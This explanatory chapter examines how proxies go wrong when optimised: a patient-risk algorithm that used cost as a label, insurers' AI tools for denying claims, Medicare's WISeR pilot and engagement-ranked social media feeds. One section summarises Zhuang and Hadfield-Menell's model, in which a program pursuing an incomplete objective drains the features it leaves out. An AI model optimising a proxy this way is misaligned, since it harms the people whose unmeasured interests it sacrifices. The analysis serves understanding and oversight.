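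### Goods that money should not buy

All the positions so far treat a sale as acceptable in itself and argue about its terms or side effects. Some philosophers hold that certain things should not have a price at all. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value goods in different ways. We use a tool, but we respect a fellow citizen and love a child, so treating everything as a commodity means valuing some things wrongly. Michael Sandel objects to the spread of markets because poverty can force people into sales that are not really voluntary, and because putting a price on a good can corrupt it. A study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gives the second objection some support. When day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for.

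Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply that the meaning of a payment depends on local custom. A gift of cash is an insult in some places and a mark of respect in others. If a useful market violates a custom, they argue, that may be a reason to change the custom. This is a strong answer to objections based only on symbolism. The day-care study is a harder case for them, because the fine changed parents' behaviour as well as the meaning of lateness. But the study shows only that this fine backfired, not that a larger one would.

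Debra Satz, in *Noxious Markets*, largely avoids the quarrel over meaning. She asks whether a market lets people face each other as equals, and offers four tests. A market becomes noxious when it scores badly enough on one or more of them:

- Extreme harm to individuals. A grain market can leave people starving because they cannot afford the going price.
- Harm to people's standing as equals. A market in votes might leave every buyer and seller better off, yet it would turn citizens into customers and give poor voters less say.
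- Weak knowledge or agency. The buyer or seller does not understand the deal, or somebody else makes it for them, as parents do when they send a child out to work.
- Vulnerability. One side is so desperate that it will take almost any terms, or needs the good urgently and has few sellers to choose from.

An economist would recognise the concern about knowledge and some of the harms as market failures, and would try to make the market work better. Satz argues that a market in votes would be no better for being well run. She also rejects, at least as a general rule, letting markets run and transferring income afterwards, because this treats a market in body parts like a market in soybeans. More cash, for example, would not restore what a child loses by working instead of going to school.

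Satz argues that the remedy for a market that fails a test should fit the failure. This need not be a ban, which may only drive the trade underground. The student in the storm is vulnerable in Satz's sense, with an urgent need and only one hotel to choose from. But the harm is a bad night in a car, and few people would want to stop hotels from selling rooms. An emergency shelter would remove the vulnerability without controlling the hotel's prices.

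## Health care: patients ranked by cost and claims screened for savings

High-risk care management is among the scarcest help American hospitals offer. It includes dedicated nurses, extra appointments and someone to coordinate a patient's various doctors. Hospitals give it to the patients who seem to need it most, and many use software to find them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

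Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms for ranking patients by cost. They had access, rare for outsiders, to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and to the medical records of the people it scored. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured and received primary care through one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

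The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. Some White patients were therefore put on the list ahead of sicker Black patients.

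To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better software would probably achieve less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which software could only predict.

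### A good forecast of the wrong thing

The program's label, the quantity it learned to predict, was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This was a proxy for how much care the patient would need.

Judged on spending, the program was fair. A score *R* is calibrated for an outcome *Y* if people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever group they belong to:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

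This equation, one of several statistical definitions of fairness, roughly held when *Y* was spending but failed when *Y* was illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Medical costs differ from medical needs because a bill records only the care a patient received. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower bills for surgery and specialists but higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending: poor people may lack transport or time off work even when insured, some doctors treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system.

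Suppose two people have identical illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $8,000 a year. The other cannot get away from work, misses appointments and costs $6,200. Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank the first patient higher, and the second would have to become sicker to catch up. A patient who has learned to do without doctors looks healthy in billing records, much as Sen's landless labourer looks content.

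### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on the same hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each program placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
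|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but affected the other columns much less. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label to another.

The table also shows that greed does not explain the choice of the standard label. Extra nursing saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, so a payer who cared only about savings would want to find the patients with the most avoidable costs. The standard label finds fewer of them than the avoidable-cost label does. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built and used similar tools. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used ones by how well they predicted cost. The problem was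 the proxy, which was cheap, available and respectable, and an organisation with no interest in profit could adopt it as easily as an insurer.

Doctors did little to correct the algorithm's under-selection of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

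The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own records of 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version.

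Cost forecasts are still appropriate when the purpose is to estimate spending. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for Americans over 65 and some disabled people, uses one to set what it pays private insurers for each member. The rules for tools that guide care have become stricter. In 2024 the federal health department banned discrimination through such tools and gave hospitals and insurers that receive federal money until May 2025 to start looking for tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. That search does not cover the label, which caused the problem in this case. A separate rule, in effect from January 2025, required companies that sell certified health-record software to disclose what their predictive tools produce and how they had tested them for fairness. By the end of that year the department had proposed to withdraw it.

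### Goodhart's law and the tasks nobody measures

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about the money supply, but Goodhart's law now usually means, more broadly, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Medicare's payments to private insurers rise with the illnesses on a member's record, and insurers have responded by recording more diagnoses than doctors record for similar patients in the traditional scheme. The hospital's cost score failed without any manipulation, because spending was already a poor guide to Black patients' needs before anyone put it in a program. Checking a proxy for manipulation is therefore not enough to show that it is accurate.

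In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding even a perfectly accurate measure can do damage when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a clinic's nurses phone patients and also visit patients at home to find out who has stopped taking their medicine. The clinic's computer logs the time spent on calls, but nobody can measure the work done on visits. Suppose also that the benefit of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours do the most good. On a flat salary, the nurses work 98 hours a week in total, split evenly between the two tasks. The clinic then offers a generous bonus for each hour of calls.

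| Arrangement | Hours of calls | Hours of visits | Benefit of calls | Benefit of visits | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 49 | 49 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Bonus for calls | 144 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| What the clinic hoped for | 72 | 72 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |

With the bonus, the nurses work almost 50% more and the logged hours nearly triple, so the clinic's reports look excellent, but the patients are worse off than before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be the best contract even when one of the tasks is easy to measure, because a bonus for that task draws effort away from the others. Another solution is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The result depends on the tasks competing for time; if each call ended with the nurse booking a visit, a bonus for calls might increase both.

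*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, applied the same idea to software. In its model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, but the program's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The clinic's bonus has *J* = 1 and *L* = 2. Because resources are limited, the program eventually has to take from the features outside its objective to keep improving those inside it. The paper gives exact conditions under which optimising any such objective without end makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. The situation can improve at first, so early gains are little evidence that it will keep improving.

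In the clinic, the damage stops when visits reach zero. The theorem's worst case requires a neglected feature that can keep getting worse and a program powerful enough to keep making it worse. The hospital's score met neither condition, since it only ranked people for a fixed number of places. Social media companies, which rank posts by engagement as a proxy for what users value, optimise much harder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either writing an objective that accounts for all the features, for instance by penalising changes to those it would otherwise ignore, or having a person revise the objective repeatedly as the program runs. The 84% improvement came from a revision of this kind, which required somebody to look at the neglected feature first.

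### Software for an insurer that keeps what it does not spend

A hospital gains nothing by picking the wrong patients for extra nursing, but an insurer gains, at least in the short run, by refusing to pay for care. About half of the people on Medicare belong to private plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount per member, so the insurer saves money on each day of care it refuses to cover.

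UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a program called nH Predict to forecast how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The program based each forecast on the records of similar past patients. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast.

Even an unbiased forecast becomes unfair when an insurer uses it as a limit. Suppose the forecast for a certain injury is a 17-day stay, and half of patients need less time and half need more. Patients who recover quickly go home early anyway, but if payment stops at day 17, the half who need longer lose coverage while they still need care. The typical stay is a proxy for what a particular patient needs, and it ignores how that patient differs from others.

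Families of patients sued in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, in a case named after the estate of Gene Lokken, alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower, but the sickest patients may also be the least able to appeal.

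Broader figures have the same limitation. According to the health research organisation KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and at least partly won more than 80% of the appeals. So of every 100 denials, insurers reversed roughly 10 and upheld about 2 on appeal, while the other 88 were never appealed. At those rates, an insurer that refuses a $10,000 stay can expect to save about $9,000, before the cost of handling appeals, whether or not the patient needed the care. A program trained to maximise savings on such records would learn to refuse. The plaintiffs do not need to show that nH Predict worked this way, because a forecast of recovery times can have the same effect if managers enforce it strictly.

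The central allegation remains unproven, and UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff, families and care providers to plan. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two to continue. These rest on company policy documents that told members clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reported in late September that the case had forced the company to hand over internal information. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, but he describes the status of the case more carefully than the viral posts he was correcting.

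In another suit, six employers accuse UnitedHealth of the opposite fault, approving improper claims (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). Their plans are self-insured, so the employer pays for the care and UnitedHealth only administers the claims. Refusing a claim would therefore have saved money for the employer, not for UnitedHealth. These allegations are also unproven, but the two lawsuits together fit a simple explanation, that the company is stricter about claims when its own money is at stake.

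Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and barred them from refusing care based on an algorithm's output alone. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make decisions to refuse care. These rules help only if the reviewer is free to disagree with the software, and a manager who tracks deviations of 1% from its output can take that freedom away. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) calls for more openness about how AI tools approve or deny claims.

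### Medicare pays for refusals

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required them to get approval before providing a service. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1% of its spending on doctors' and outpatient services needed advance approval in 2023. That began to change in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR).

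The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is expected to run until the end of 2031. A technology company in each state uses AI and other software to check whether a planned procedure meets Medicare's existing rules. A doctor may treat a patient without this check, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

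*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, contrasts the new payment method with the usual one. Medicare pays its ordinary contractors what it costs them to review a claim, whatever they decide, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns nothing for an approval. For a refused request, CMS starts with the average cost of the procedure in the region, applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the company's accuracy and speed.

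As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal and lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company loses its payment if an appeal overturns the refusal. According to National Law Review, it also gets nothing if it approves a resubmitted request within 120 days.

Losing payment for overturned refusals can be a weak deterrent, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a refusal that stands earns the company $500, and one that is overturned earns nothing and costs $50 in extra reviewing. If patients or doctors overturn one wrongful refusal in four, a wrongful refusal earns the company an average of 0.75 × $500 − 0.25 × $50, or $362.50. Wrongful refusals stop being profitable only when about 91% of them are overturned. Losing a payment leaves the company roughly where it would have been had it approved the treatment. Deterrence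 therefore has to come from CMS's audits, because a poor accuracy score reduces the company's pay on its other refusals, and CMS can expel it from the pilot. In June 2026 the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress asked CMS when it would release the first audit, and how many refusals doctors had overturned by arguing their case with a reviewer.

The best public figures so far cover the early weeks in Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the company there approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. So it later approved about 22 of every 38 requests that it had not approved at first. Some of the first answers may have been wrong, and in other cases the doctor may have left out a document. Medicare Advantage plans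 often approve more than 90% of requests, but even a perfect screen would approve a smaller share under WISeR, because CMS chose procedures it thought doctors overused.

The pilot's start was chaotic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for its records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients in the first thousand pages. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes warnings, found in a later batch, that CMS sent to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had promised an initial decision within three days. CMS told the Washington company that it had noticed "denial patterns that raise questions". The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed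 launch. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone.

### The case for screening

Traditional Medicare has its own incentive problem, because it pays for each service and so rewards doctors for doing more. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, accepts this reasoning but considers the WISeR pilot a failure. Useless procedures waste money and can also harm patients. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists pain, bleeding and infection among the avoidable harms, and gives the example of keyhole surgery on arthritic knees. WISeR excludes emergencies and procedures that would be dangerous to delay. CMS also argues that software can speed up approvals. Private plans told CMS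 (2025) that they could approve some requests almost instantly when the rules were clear.

Some evidence now suggests that the screening reduces treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. The study compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other screened procedures fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of procedures that CMS had planned to screen but never did showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the screening caused the drop.

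The effect weakened in the second quarter, perhaps because doctors learned what to write on the forms or because delayed patients eventually got their treatment. More importantly, the study could not show whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. The operations avoided in a 22% fall might all have been useless, or many might have relieved pain, and the companies would be paid the same either way. Untreated pain, like the value of a home visit, is much harder to measure than averted spending or the clinic's phone calls. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis implies that rewards should be weaker in such cases, and Medicare already pays its ordinary contractors that way. But a company with no stake in the savings has little reason to look hard for waste.

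CMS has reduced the burden on doctors with good records. Virtix Health, the Washington company, announced on its *WISeR Model* page that from June 2026 doctors and suppliers with an approval rate of at least 80% would be exempt for a year. The exemption also removes many requests that a company would be wrong to refuse. The money at stake is still small, and in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, though CMS may later add regions and procedures.

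Congress has come close to ending the WISeR pilot. The Government Accountability Office ruled in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect, which allowed a vote on repeal. The Senate rejected repeal in July by 50 votes to 46. A House committee had voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but that bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026.

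## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

When someone opens X, the social network formerly called Twitter, software picks 35 posts for them from a few thousand candidates. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube make similar selections. Early social media feeds showed the newest posts from the accounts a person followed. Most feeds now rank posts by how much engagement they are likely to get. Engagement means anything users do that the company can record, such as clicking, replying, sharing or watching.

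Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising. The economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán explains in ProMarket that their business depends on keeping people on the platform so that they view or click on as many ads as possible. If every tenth item in a feed is an ad, someone who scrolls through 200 items instead of 100 sees 20 ads instead of 10. Engagement is therefore a reasonable proxy for profit. Companies also use it as a proxy for what users want, on the theory that people spend time on things they like, but this use is much harder to defend.

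### From sixty predictions to one feed

X's system is the easiest to examine because the company released its ranking code in August 2026 (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, 2026). X describes a post's score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide whose author read the code with the help of AI, describes the scoring steps.

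The system first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a neural network estimates about sixty quantities. They include the probability that this user will like the post, reply to it, share it, mute its author or report it, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each estimate *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

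score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The system then adjusts the scores in several ways. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75%. Next, the system selects 50 posts, drops any that break its visibility rules, and shows 35.

Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by *Business Insider*, lists the main weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. The table applies some of these weights to two posts, with invented predictions for one user.

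| Prediction | Weight | Photo of a heron | Insult to the user's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.117 | 0.293 |

The insult scores higher mostly because the user is more likely to reply to it, and the formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one. The formula does count disapproval through the predicted chance of a report, and the insult would score below the heron if that chance rose from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 800. But people often argue with posts they would never report.

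The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done. A weight of −234 for reports therefore does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some users believed. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledging that angry replies had caused people to see more of what angered them. Bier wrote that X had recently boosted predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. That figure is Bier's own, but the published code does raise the weight on a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed about an earlier version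 of the formula that platforms adjust their weights often, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

Advertisers provide some restraint. At the last step, X's system arranges the feed so that ads appear only next to posts it classes as safe for brands. This protects the advertiser's image, but the user may still see an insult a few posts further down.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

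In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether engagement would be a good guide for a company that cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, each user has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. With probability *p*, the post on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each post and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each post, it remains interested with probability *q*.

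A session then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and each of them brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. When interest runs out, the user can leave only after a post that fails to tempt the impulsive self. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each one costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives

expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

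expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. The company observes only the first.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the company picks posts with a higher *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

| *p* | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
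|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises until the user suddenly quits, much as heavy users sometimes delete their accounts. Just before the user quits, sessions last 20 posts and are worth nothing to them. The company could also reach 20 posts by leaving *p* at zero and raising *q* to 0.95 with posts that hold the user's real interest, and those sessions would be worth 20. The company cannot tell from session length alone which kind of session it has produced.

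Tempting posts can also be good ones. If *v* = 2 + *p*, the user benefits most at a *p* of about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 posts. A company maximising engagement would raise *p* to about 0.95, where sessions would last almost 30 posts and the user's benefit would again be zero. Raising engagement would first increase the user's benefit and then reduce it, a pattern familiar from Goodhart's law.

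The model counts only the reflective self's view of what is good. A hedonist would also give some weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment, which would make long sessions look less wasteful. The model also assumes that users foresee their own weakness and so avoid any platform that would leave them worse off overall. They could be worse off than if the platform did not exist only if they underestimate the temptation, or if the platform has made life without it worse.

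Return visits are better evidence than long sessions that users value a feed, because opening the app is a more deliberate choice than continuing to scroll. Companies test whether changes to their algorithms affect how often users come back. But people also come back out of habit, or because their friends are there.

### What the ranking favours

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from the accounts the user followed. They then mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each.

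The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the answers vary. A shift of 0.24 SD would move an average tweet above about 59% of the tweets in the chronological feed. Compared with tweets in that feed, tweets in the ranked feed were angrier (0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD).

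Readers liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, the feed that increased time spent was not the one readers said they preferred.

Ranking tweets by what users say they want also has a drawback. The researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets by political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on the other side. The ten were chosen from only about twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones by opponents.

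Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a test on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders write their own feeds, so the researchers knew exactly what their algorithms did. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement and another by time. The third gave less prominence to people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

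*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* compared an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one on Bluesky over eight weeks around an election. The engagement feed raised the amount of moral outrage by up to 79% after the election. Toxic posts rose by 13–17%. Users of the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. Bluesky's users lean left, and the weeks around an election are not typical.

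In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. Replies may explain much of this.

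People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied to what they opposed. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from the rest. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, perhaps because X carries more right-wing posts or because Democrats argue with them more. The study observed users without changing their feeds, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch, though Bier's account of the reply predictor supports that explanation.

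Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes a browser extension the team built to re-rank posts by the values people say they hold. Epstein warns that the extension could produce feeds that just echo a person's tastes, as happened when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference.

### Does it change anyone's politics?

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily make them angrier. In the largest test, a team led by the political scientist Andrew Guess worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to replace the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. Users spent less time on the platforms, and the political content they saw changed substantially, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared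 posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could compare the effect of turning the ranking on with the effect of turning it off.

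Turning on the ranked feed made people more engaged and moved some of their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported, their hostility towards the other party, or their well-being.

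The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. People who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts even in their chronological feeds than people who had not. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the same accounts, so they continue to see posts from many of the same people. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been different to begin with. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not rule out differences in personality.

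The rightward shift is also hard to attribute to engagement ranking in general. Another platform's algorithm might promote the left or both sides, and the owner's preferences may affect the result.

The X and Meta studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Neither found a change in partisanship or in hostility between the parties, but these attitudes rarely change much in a few weeks. The effects in the X study were on narrower questions about current events, where opinions are less settled.

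Chronological feeds also have drawbacks. In the Meta study, the chronological feed contained less uncivil language on Facebook, but on both platforms it contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had changed its standard algorithm around the election to reduce unreliable news, which may have narrowed the difference between the two feeds.

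Experiments that directly changed the ranking of hostile posts have had small effects on hostility between the parties. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports one with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. Ranking the most hostile political posts lower for ten days narrowed the gap between users' feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

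All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might adapt how they write, and the effects of that could be larger than any the studies measured.

### What a calmer feed would cost the company

In the summer of 2022, Jiménez-Durán and three colleagues tested how toxic content affects engagement by asking 742 people to install a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. It hid anything that a language classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. People whose extension was hiding posts spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer ads.

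People may engage with toxic posts without enjoying them. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, but some of the same posts lowered the value they placed on the experience. The researchers measured this value by how much money people wanted in return for reading similar posts again. Curiosity seems to explain part of the engagement, which is consistent with the impulsive self in the model.

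Some of the lost time went to other platforms such as Reddit. A company that cleans up its feed when its rivals don't therefore loses some of its users' time to them, which gives it less reason to do so.

The trade-off is sometimes less clear. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking simultaneously on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension for up to six months during and after the 2024 election campaign. One version promoted compassionate or carefully reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

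Across the five versions, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale, which would reverse about two and a half years of the average American increase. If the ten outcomes the researchers had registered in advance were independent and none of the feeds had any real effect, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one outcome passed the usual test of significance. The ten-day experiment found a similar result, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

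Well-being did not detectably change, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The two versions with the worst reported experiences had added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. People may have found such posts unpleasant, or missed the ones they replaced. On Bluesky, by contrast, users of the feed that played down extreme accounts enjoyed the platform more after the election than users of the engagement feed.

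So X may have been giving up both some use and some social peace. That would be inefficient even for the company, if it wants people to stay longer. One possible reason is the local maximum Bator described, because a company that tests one small change at a time may never try a very different feed. But a few extra seconds of use don't necessarily bring extra revenue, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

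### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The wasted part of a session in the two-selves model is an internality, a harm that people do to themselves. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. In an earlier experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The participants' well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but most still wanted a substantial payment to stay away for another month.

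When the browser extension hid toxic posts, users' own posts became less toxic. Toxic posts therefore also make the platform worse for people who never see them, because those who do see them write more toxic posts themselves. This harm is an externality, since it falls on people who did not choose it, and better self-control would not remove it.

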